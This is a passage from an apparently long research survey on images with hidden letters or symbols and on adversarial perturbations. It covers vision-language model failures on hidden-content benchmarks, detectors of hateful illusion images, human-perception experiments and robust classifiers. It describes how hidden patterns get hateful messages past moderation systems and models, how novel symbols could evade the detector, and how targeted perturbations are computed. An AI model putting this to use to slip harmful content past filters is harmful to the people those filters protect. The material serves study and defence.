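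A control weight sets how strongly the letters influence the scene. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used weights from 1.2 to 1.4 to make HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. Below 1.2, people couldn't see the hidden content, and above 1.4 the scenes looked unnatural. The usable range was narrow, though these limits apply to one generator and one version of ControlNet.

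### Faint without being small

A simpler way to hide a letter is to darken part of a picture slightly. Suppose a letter covers a quarter of a 1,000 by 1,000 grey image and lowers the brightness there by 0.1. This changes 250,000 values, and the L2 norm of the change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{250{,}000} = 50$. The table compares this change with the cat drawing enlarged to the same resolution.

| Pattern | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
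|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter | 250,000 | 25,000 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Cat, solid black | 39,900 | 39,900 | 200 | 1 |
| Cat at 10% opacity | 39,900 | 3,990 | 20 | 0.1 |

The letter is as faint as the 10% cat, but it changes six times as many pixels and has two and a half times the L2 norm. It covers far more of the image than the solid cat does.

The detail of the scene hides the letter, which would have a contrast of roughly 20% on plain mid-grey, far above the threshold for reading. If that detail makes each pixel's brightness vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the letter's shift of 0.1 is only half as large as the variation. Shrinking the picture from 1,000 pixels wide to 100 replaces each block of 10 by 10 pixels with its average. This reduces the standard deviation to 0.02 but leaves the letter's shift at 0.1, which is now five times as large as the variation. Shrinking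 a real photograph helps less, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and averaging them removes less of the variation.

Subtracting the shift would erase the letter and leave the scene unchanged. In a generated scene, however, the objects themselves form the letters, so erasing "Faith" from the bench would mean moving or removing the ornaments. The size of that change depends on what replaces them.

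### People read the letters and models describe the scene

Li and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on the pictures in HC-Bench. The models found between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden words or objects when asked directly what was hidden. When the question named the hidden word or figure and asked whether it was there, the best score rose only to 10.71%. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help, and neither did worked examples.

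Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised every model's score to between 91% and 100%. If the direct question failed, the test allowed a follow-up question that named the hidden content, so a model could pass by agreeing. But the models rarely agreed when shown the full-size pictures, so agreement alone can't explain the rise.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built IlluChar, a larger and harder set of 1,000 by 1,000 pixel pictures that hide digits, English letters and Chinese characters. Some backgrounds are generated scenes, such as a snowy valley or a futuristic city. Others are textures in which the character differs slightly from its surroundings, for instance in dot size or stripe width.

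Tu and colleagues also gave each model four versions of every picture. One was the original. A program made the other three by removing the high frequencies, shrinking the result to between 10% and 40% of its width and placing it on a white background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | Textures | Scenes | Textures, four versions | Scenes, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
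| People | 99.5 | 99.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 3.8 | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0 | 4.4 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.5 | 4.9 | 83.5 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 62.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 5.2 | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 58.6 | 41.9 |

Across both kinds of background, the smaller Qwen model improved from 13.0% to 84.0%. All six models could recognize the characters themselves, reading at least 87% of them on a plain white background. Asking the models to imagine squinting or standing far away had almost no effect.

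Tu and colleagues discarded 5.5% of the pictures because the hidden characters were unreadable. This favoured people, but it is far too few pictures to explain a gap of more than 70 points. The ten participants also had the advantage of unlimited time, and all of them squinted or moved back from the screen, whereas a model receives one fixed version of the picture. When each picture appeared for only one second, people's accuracy fell to 60%.

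Tu and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that people need to adjust how they look. The drop is consistent with that, but it could also occur because a short display leaves less time to search the picture and identify a complicated character. Even under the time limit, people did far better than models that saw the unfiltered pictures.

### Whether fine detail distracts the models

Tu and colleagues attribute the failures to a "high-frequency attention bias", in which fine background detail draws a model's attention away from the coarse character. They measured where CLIP's image encoder, a common component of vision-language models, directed its strongest attention. For characters on plain white, nearly all of it fell on the character. For the illusions, the share was 59.6%. Removing high frequencies raised it to 73.7%, and also shrinking the picture raised it to 88.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B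 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same trend, and their accuracy rose as well.

The experiment shows that fine detail interferes with reading the character. It is weaker evidence that misplaced attention is the cause. Filtering also makes the character easier to see, so attention would probably move to it in any system that responds to visible patterns. More than half of the strongest attention was on the character even before filtering. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small text, models also often attended to the right place but gave the wrong answer.

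The size of the characters matters too. On textures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 74.4% with small characters but only 1.7% with large ones, even though models usually have more trouble with small objects. Tu and colleagues made the characters smaller by fitting longer strings into the same picture, and models read large characters slightly less well even on plain white, but neither difference comes close to explaining the drop.

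For large characters, removing high frequencies solved only part of the problem. Filtering them out without shrinking the image gave Qwen3-VL-8B an accuracy of 42.8%, shrinking without filtering gave 31.8%, and doing both gave 77.2%. Shrinking may help because a model divides a picture into small patches, and a large character spreads over so many of them that its parts are hard to combine.

The three filtered versions also suggest how much detail a model needs. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy when given the original picture and only one filtered version. The cycles are for characters 600 pixels wide (the smallest that counted as large) and 150 pixels wide (the largest that counted as small).

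| Frequencies kept, in cycles per image | Picture shrunk to | Cycles across a 600-pixel character | Accuracy, large characters | Cycles across a 150-pixel character | Accuracy, small characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 10% | 3.6 | 76.1% | 0.9 | 47.0% |
| Up to 12 | 20% | 7.3 | 54.3% | 1.8 | 74.7% |
| Up to 25 | 40% | 15 | 15.1% | 3.8 | 88.0% |

For both sizes, the model did best when just under 4 cycles fitted across the character and the shrunken character was 60 pixels wide. Since the filter and the shrinking changed together, these results can't separate the benefit of removing detail from the benefit of a convenient size. They do explain why no single version works for every picture. The strongest filter leaves only 0.9 cycles across small characters, about the minimum people need to name most blurred letters.

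The hybrid images are evidence against a general preference for fine detail, since most Qwen3.5 models and the InternVL3.5 models chose the coarse object more often than the fine one. But the coarse part of those images included frequencies of up to 34 cycles per image, which is much finer than a large hidden letter. A model could name the coarse object in a hybrid and still miss a letter that depends on 3 or 4 cycles per image. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested were mostly less sensitive than people to low frequencies, which would make very coarse patterns harder for them to detect even without any distraction.

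Li and colleagues instead attribute the failures to large pictures filling a model's internal representation with repeated information. They counted about 1,000 near-identical entries for full-size pictures and about 10 for the shrunken ones. But a smaller picture produces fewer entries of every kind, so the count would fall whether or not repetition caused the failures.

Some of the hidden information survives inside the models. Gavrikov and colleagues tried to make models name the coarse object in a hybrid by rewording the question, but the best wording worked at most 67.5% of the time. They then trained 32 short lists of numbers and added them to the image data inside two models, leaving the models unchanged. Both models then named the coarse object about 99% of the time, on objects not used in training. Other lists made the same models name the fine object 87% and 99% of the time. So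 both readings were available to the image encoder, but the models' normal processing didn't let a written instruction choose between them.

Tu and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on 2,500 pictures from IlluChar. It got better at reading IlluChar's characters but stayed about as bad at finding other kinds of hidden pattern.

### Finding hateful images

Hidden patterns can get hateful messages past the automatic filters that websites use. In 2025 Yiting Qu and colleagues built HatefulIllusion, a set of images that hide slurs, extremist symbols and harmless digits in ordinary-looking scenes. Chen and Soydaner (2026) report in *Now You See the Hate* that six moderation systems detected at most about a quarter of the hateful pictures, and nine vision-language models at most 10.2%.

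Chen and Soydaner's detector uses seven versions of each picture, including the original. The other six are made by raising the contrast, tracing and joining edges, blurring, and separating a figure from its background in three ways. CLIP turns each version into a list of numbers, which the detector compares with those for the same seven versions of every known slur, symbol and digit. A small trained network weights the versions for each picture, and another uses the combined result to classify the picture as hateful or not.

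The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful pictures and the accuracy on harmless ones. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple filters, without training | about 60% at most |
| Trained detector, original picture only | 79.5% |
| Trained detector, seven versions with equal weight | 89.1% |
| Trained detector, seven versions with learned weights | 93.2% |

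Most of the gain over the original picture comes from having several versions. Choosing the weights for each picture adds about 4 points, little more than the 3.1-point variation between training runs. The blurred version usually got the most weight for slurs, and its weight rose for both slurs and symbols when the pattern was fainter.

The score of 79.5% is also a clue to why models fail. The detector was given only the unfiltered picture, and Chen and Soydaner left CLIP unchanged, so CLIP's ordinary output must contain a good deal of information about the hidden pattern. However, telling hateful pictures from harmless ones is easier than reading an unknown word.

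On 1,170 test pictures, the detector missed 41 hateful ones and flagged 17 harmless ones. Most of the misses were faint symbols. The detector can only find messages that resemble an entry in its library, so someone could evade it with a new symbol until a moderator adds that symbol.

Chen and Soydaner also used HC-Bench to test Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model than any that Li and colleagues had tried. It identified 17.0% of the hidden content in the original pictures and only 2.7% after they were shrunk to 64 pixels, so shrinking doesn't always help. It scored 98.2% with the transformed versions, but that figure may be too high because an answer counted as correct if any one of the versions produced it. The rules came from Li and colleagues' test, in which some questions name the hidden content, so a model that sometimes agrees by chance would have had several opportunities to be marked correct.

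### Newer models and models with tools

Newer models still do much worse than people on unfiltered pictures. *GestaltBench* included 394 scenes with a hidden English word, and the prompts included a hint that the elements of the scene formed letters, as if seen from a distance. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, reading 8.4% of the words. GPT-5.5 read 2.0%, less than half as many as GPT-4o, which came out two years earlier. Seven people averaged 83% on a sample of the pictures. For hidden animals, the best model scored 5% and people scored 80%.

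The models in that test could not use tools and had one attempt per picture. Extra reasoning may not help much by itself. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) reports that thinking before answering did not reliably help models detect or describe an illusion, and that it sometimes made Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 worse. Thinking helped far more with questions about why an illusion works. This fits the other evidence, since reasoning can't supply a letter that the model hasn't picked up from the picture.

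A model that can edit images could blur and shrink them as Tu and colleagues' program did, since both operations take only a few lines of code. In *VTC-Bench* (2026), the ability to process images with code raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 31.9% to 36.6% on a broad range of visual tasks. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave a model tools to draw lines, crop regions, compare them side by side and isolate colours in classic illusions. With these tools, the model could handle unfamiliar variants, but it sometimes placed its lines accurately and then reached the wrong conclusion from them.

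Neither study used hidden letters, so they don't show whether a model would try blurring a picture that looks like an ordinary street. Models can also answer questions about classic illusions from memory, whereas they have to find a word hidden in a newly generated scene by examining the picture. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested models on 14 well-known illusions, including two circles of equal size that look unequal because of the circles around them. GPT-4o correctly said both how things looked and how they really were for 75% of the pictures. Shinozaki and colleagues then altered the pictures so that the apparent difference was real. GPT-4o gave both answers correctly for only 14% of the altered versions of pictures it had got right, and usually repeated the textbook answer that the two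 were equal.

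## Computed perturbations that change what people see

In an adversarial example, a program calculates the changes to the image, and no person decides what they should look like. Someone who hides a word in a street scene, by contrast, chooses the word and checks that people can read it.

Dai and Gifford's theorem doesn't show whether small computed perturbations also affect people, because it covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. In experiments on photographs, perturbations computed with ordinary networks barely shift people's answers, but those computed with robust networks can make most people see a different animal.

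### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation with ten networks at once, because a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network an input filter that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does, so that the perturbations could depend only on detail people can see. In the main comparison, each perturbation had an L-infinity size of 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice.

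The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of black-and-white masking patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some cat photographs were unaltered, some carried a perturbation towards "dog", and some carried the same perturbation turned upside down. Turning the perturbation upside down preserves all its norms but breaks its match with the photograph. The upside-down versions changed the answers of two test networks in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

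People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones, so clutter alone can't explain the errors. The effect was modest, with accuracy falling by less than 10% compared with unaltered photographs (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*).

In another condition, neither answer was correct and the perturbations were slightly larger, at 40/255. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted animal more than half the time, so the perturbations gave people some information about the targeted class as well as obscuring the original one.

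Elsayed and colleagues argue that people who answer "dog" after a brief glimpse of the perturbed cat are mistaken, because people with unlimited time generally still see the original animal. If the perturbation had really turned the cat into a dog, "dog" would be the right answer.

### Guessing what a machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked whether people can guess the label a network gives to an image that fools it. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had looked at some pictures and given surprising answers, and asked them to work out those answers. Five of the experiments used abstract patterns or coloured static that networks labelled as familiar objects, and few of the images overall were ordinary photographs.

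Zhou and Firestone reported how many people matched the machine more often than they would by guessing. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often people matched it on average.

| Images | Choices | People who beat guessing | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random second label | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
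| Abstract patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the third row. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a person who matched the machine on only two images counted as agreeing with it. By the same count, 45% of participants who couldn't see the images would agree with it. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the images.

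Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. A network labelled one pattern, an orange curve, as a volcano. When the other three labels were drawn at random from the set, people matched the network on 50% of such images, against 25% by guessing. When the other labels also suited the pattern, such as a lighter or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%. Random labels made the first test easy, and the researchers made the second hard by picking tempting labels by eye. But the network chose its label with over 99% confidence from all the labels it could give, which people clearly could not do. On new static images that the researchers computed themselves, people did no better than chance.

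Among Zhou and Firestone's images, the photographs with a noisy corner come closest to ordinary pictures with a small change. The noise covers about 2% of the pixels but makes a network label a subway train as a milk can. The noise sometimes looks like a small version of the new object, so participants could have chosen the network's label because they noticed a tiny milk can beside the train, while still seeing the train as a train.

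Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a network can only output the label that fits best. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon, the network's answer, in the altered panda photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues made famous. They attribute this partly to the limits of eyesight, which would hide such faint changes however people categorise objects. Dujmović and colleagues think eyesight can't be the main reason, because one method produced some images that people could decipher and others that they couldn't.

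### Choosing between two altered photographs

A faint perturbation is unlikely to change what people say they see in a clear photograph of an omelette. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) therefore showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. One version might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked which omelette looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because both pictures showed the same omelette, only the perturbations could guide the choice.

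People tended to choose the version the networks would pick. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture. Across perturbations with L-infinity sizes of 2/255 to 16/255, the 389 participants chose as predicted about 6 percentage points more often than chance. At 2/255, they did so 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to design the perturbations chose as predicted 85.3% of the time.

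A shift from 50% to 52% is statistically reliable with this many people, but it doesn't mean anyone saw a cat. Participants classifying single pictures made relatively few errors even at 16/255. With perturbations of 32/255 and unlimited time, people telling cats from dogs were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for upside-down perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference could be because the upright perturbations cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog.

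Object shape seems to matter. In another experiment, people chose between perturbations from two networks of similar accuracy and preferred those from the network that relied more on shape. Its perturbations also had stronger edges, often along the contours of the photographed object. Edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so it accounts for only a little of the preference.

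### Perturbations designed with robust networks

All of these perturbations came mostly or entirely from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary network with three robust ones of the same design, which were adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 1, 3 or 10.

To make a perturbation, a program starts with the unaltered photograph $x$ and repeats this step up to 2,000 times:

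$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k,\, y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error for the correct label $y$, and $\nabla_\delta$ gives the direction in which changing the pixels increases that error fastest. The program takes a step of size $\eta$ in that direction. If the perturbation then exceeds the L2 limit $\epsilon$, $\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon$ brings it back within the limit. To steer a picture towards a chosen category, the program reduces the error for that category instead.

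The researchers tested 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Follow-up tests with displays of 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the effect occurs even when people are less rushed than they were in Elsayed and colleagues' study.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With the robust network trained at a limit of 3, an L2 change of 30 led people to choose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. People guessing among nine labels would do so 89% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show that they saw something new. The perturbation might only have made the original animal unrecognisable.

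The targeted perturbations are stronger evidence. When the program altered a picture towards a chosen animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of the same L2 size leaves objects recognisable.

The researchers also mixed each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal until the L2 change reached 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so this is like overlaying the second photograph at 23% opacity. The mixture didn't make people more likely to name the target, although a computed perturbation of the same size could make them see, for example, a dog.

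The method also worked with other starting images. People named the target animal 51% of the time when the method started from other collections' photographs of the nine kinds of animal, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The last two figures are less impressive than they look because noise contains no animal and an arbitrary picture may not either. With only nine animals to choose from, even a slight resemblance could determine which one people chose. For some target animals, the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

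To compare people with networks, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbed pictures on a second robust network, which had the same design and training but a different random start. Testing the network used to compute the perturbations would have been unfair, because nobody can compute a perturbation from inside a human brain. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the second network. The gap between people and ordinary networks is far larger, but Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks' category boundaries still differ from people's.

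### How large a change of 30 is

Each photograph in this experiment was a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, made up of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The largest possible L2 distance between two such images is 388, so a change of 30 is about 8% of the maximum.

An L2 change of 30, spread evenly, moves each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$, or about 20 steps out of 255. If it is concentrated in solid strokes, it equals a black line of 300 pixels on white paper, because $\sqrt{3 \times 300} = 30$. Making most viewers see a photographed dog as another animal takes a smaller L2 change than erasing the solid black-line drawing of a cat from a colour image, which takes 77.5.

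Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "wormholes" because they are short routes between distant categories. They don't claim that every photograph has a wormhole to every category. But they regard their figures as lower bounds on people's sensitivity, because researchers might find even smaller changes that work by using a network that matched human vision better.

### Why robust networks draw recognisable parts

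Perturbations from ordinary networks look like noise but contain more than that. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for one photograph with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged all 2,700 perturbations. Averaging cancels out the speckle that differs between networks and leaves whatever they have in common.

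The researchers strengthened the averaged perturbations and showed them to people on their own, without the photographs. People picked the right object from 20 labels 80.7% of the time. A test network was right 56% of the time on the averaged perturbations, but only 5.5% of the time on perturbations from a single network, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Most of these perturbations looked like a negative of the photographed object. Adding a negative reduces the contrast of the object's features, which partly erases them. When Menn and colleagues aimed for a particular class, the perturbations added features instead. A hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock, and a Siamese cat gained stripes and orange fur when the target was a tiger. This worked only for similar classes. Different networks turned a car into a snake in different ways, so averaging their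 perturbations cancelled them out.

The recognisable part of a perturbation also causes most of the loss in accuracy. Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs. Perturbing only the object, by 0.02 per value, reduced their accuracy to 32–37%, while perturbing only the background reduced it to 61–69%, even though the background covered a larger area.

Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does inside one network what averaging does across many. A simple classifier that adds up pixel values with weights $w$ shows how. The L2 perturbation of size $\epsilon$ that raises its score the most is

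$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},$$

and it raises the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. Training against such perturbations therefore favours weights with a small norm.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear always have the same brightness, and the classifier works as long as their weights add up to 1. Weights of 3 and −2 have a norm of 3.6, 1 and 0 have a norm of 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 have a norm of 0.71. All three pairs give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but adversarial training favours the even pair, which has the smallest norm. The perturbation has the same pattern as the weights, so it changes from a light dot beside a dark one into an even patch. Across a whole image, the patches cover entire ears and muzzles, and weights on pixels that contain no useful information shrink towards zero.

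Real networks are not weighted sums, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. It fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from the network trained at a limit of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. But training at a limit of 10 made the perturbations slightly less effective at disrupting people's answers, so a higher training limit doesn't always increase the effect on people.

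### Effects on brain activity

Robust networks can also predict how small changes to a picture will affect individual sites in the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to those responses and used it to perturb new photographs, which they showed to the monkeys on the second day.

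The researchers often aimed to raise activity at one site without changing it at the others. At one site, the unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the perturbed ones averaged 514. Activity at the other sites usually changed little. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible.

The experiment did not test what the monkeys saw. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may go with the same perception, so a change could drive some cells far outside their normal range without changing what the animal recognises. The recordings also covered only about ten sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons. The experiment therefore confirms that robust networks can be used to find small changes to which the visual system is very sensitive, but it does not show that these changes alter perception.

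The evidence from human brains is less direct. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, fitted networks to fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs, then attacked the fitted models. All the models predicted the recordings about equally well, but an L2 change of 5 could drastically alter the predictions of those built on ordinary networks. A pilot experiment had put a change of that size below the level at which people notice such noise. Models built on robust networks were much steadier, and perturbations computed against them produced meaningful changes that carried over to other models. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the perturbed pictures to people in a scanner, so their results are predictions about the brain.

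### The crocodile conjecture

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos think it very unlikely that people are subject to adversarial examples in the strict sense. In their example, changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 makes a standard network label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Their crocodile conjecture is that no change within this limit could make a person see a crocodile, because people recognise objects mainly by shape and a tiny perturbation can't move an object's boundaries much.

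They also specify what would prove them wrong. People would have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the perturbation would have to stay within the limit of 0.01. Ambiguous pictures and visual illusions don't count, since adversarial examples are a problem for networks because they exist for arbitrary images.

Elsayed and colleagues' experiment falls well short of this standard. The displays were so brief that people were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, and the classes in each pair were similar. Wichmann and Geirhos consider this a sensible way to study small effects, but not a test of normal recognition.

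Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment meets more of the conditions, since people had enough time and the new categories could be very different from the old, but it doesn't meet the size limit. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 30 must change at least one value by at least 0.077, nearly eight times the limit. The table compares the perturbations on an image of this size.

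| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | 0.008 | at most 3.0 | 52% of choices go the predicted way, with 50% by chance |
| Crocodile conjecture | 0.01 | at most 3.9 | None that turns a banana into a crocodile, if the conjecture is true |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | 0.063 | at most 24 | Few errors in naming single pictures |
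| Gaziv and colleagues | at least 0.077 | 30 | 60% of answers name the chosen animal |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 0.125 | at most 49 | Accuracy falls by less than 10% in very brief displays |

A perturbation's size alone doesn't determine how much it affects what people see. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were more than twelve times the crocodile limit in L-infinity size, and may have had a larger L2 norm than Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations, but they affected people far less. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the displays. But Gaziv and colleagues compared perturbations from robust and ordinary networks with the same size limits and viewers, so the difference in their effects must come from the pattern of the changes.

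Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the change in an adversarial example for people has to be invisible. Elsayed and colleagues say this can't be a requirement, because a change that makes someone see a different object has changed what that person sees. Requiring invisibility would make people immune by definition. Wichmann and Geirhos avoid this problem by setting a numerical limit on the change, but at the limit they choose, the changes to the bananas are tiny.

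A change within a numerical limit can still be visible. Under the limit of 0.01, someone could write "crocodile" on a smooth grey wall behind the bananas by brightening the letters by two steps out of 255 and darkening the wall around them by the same amount. In good viewing conditions, people could read the word but would still see bananas.

A change large enough to see can still go unnoticed by someone who doesn't have the original image. An average shift of 20 steps out of 255 would probably be obvious next to the original photograph, but someone who sees only the altered picture may just see a cat, with no sign that the original showed a dog.

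If the perturbation makes the image look like a cat, though, it is hard to call the answer "cat" a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their images fooled people, because unhurried viewers still gave the original label. That argument is harder for Gaziv and colleagues to make, since longer displays made little difference. Their perturbations seem to replace one set of meaningful features with another, so they are better evidence that people depend on brittle semantic features than that people make the same mistakes as ordinary networks.

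Neither experiment refutes the crocodile conjecture. With Gaziv and colleagues' most effective network, more than 10% of answers named the target only when the L2 change reached about 9, more than twice the conjecture's limit. Veerabadran and colleagues found an influence within the limit, but it moved only about one choice in fifty away from chance, and only when both pictures showed the same thing.

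## Robust classifiers that miss meaningful changes

Adversarial training trains a classifier to keep its label when an image changes slightly. If the change removes the pattern that people rely on, keeping the label is a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with a handwritten 3 in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Altering 20 of its 784 pixels makes people see a 5, but a classifier robust to changes of that size still labels it a 3.

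In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change within a set norm limit leads people to give the picture a new label, but the classifier keeps the old one. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the classifier's label changes.

### Turning one digit into another

To make these pictures, a program takes a digit, such as an 8, and tries small shifts and rotations to find the most similar digit of another class. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters and applies combinations of these clusters to the original, since a few are often enough to change the digit. An 8 becomes a 3 if it loses the strokes on its left side. The successful changes altered 26 pixels on average. A simpler version of the program could alter every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

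Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit.

| Change | Pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount, by program | 55% |
| Any pixels by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Any pixels by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Any pixels by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Any pixels by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

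Goodfellow argued for L-infinity limits partly because the closest two images of different digits in the collection are 0.76 apart by that norm. But that distance only covers images in the collection, and other images can be readable too. With a limit of 0.4, an editor can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, making the two almost equally strong.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the pictures that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people's new labels.

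| Classifier | A few pixels by any amount | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a different kind of defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary network in every column, though the two right-hand columns are based on fairly few pictures. Some of the changes to the pictures were larger than the classifiers' designers had planned for, so not every failure contradicts the designers' claims. In a further test, networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often, and even a network trained with a limit of 0.1 did worse than one with no defence.

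Another classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its correct label. The guarantee assumes that the original label stays correct however the change alters the picture. People relabelled 37% of the 100 pictures that the program made at this limit and 88% of the hand-made ones. The classifier agreed with people on 63% and 12% of these pictures, respectively, the same scores that a classifier that never changed its answer would get.

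### Why no single limit works

Let $O(x)$ be the label that people give an image $x$, let $y$ be its original label, and let $\bot$ mean that people give no label. The size of the smallest change that gives the image a new label is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Because of the $\bot$, wiping the cat drawing off the page wouldn't count. The change has to turn the picture into something else.

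Pixel norms don't match people's judgement, because a change that replaces an image's label can be no larger than one that preserves it. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to see. If a classifier is trained to ignore changes only up to a limit below 19, it may still fail on the noise, but a limit above 19 pushes it to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The same problem arises in any collection of photographs with small objects, since replacing a small object takes only a small change.

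Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as solving the original classification problem. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The argument is about what a limit on a norm can guarantee. It doesn't show that every classifier must make one mistake or the other. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither, but it would fail the standard robustness test whenever a change within the limit altered what the picture showed. Dai and Gifford reached a similar view from their theorem about all possible images, but the digits show the problem in pictures people actually use.

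### Ignoring too much

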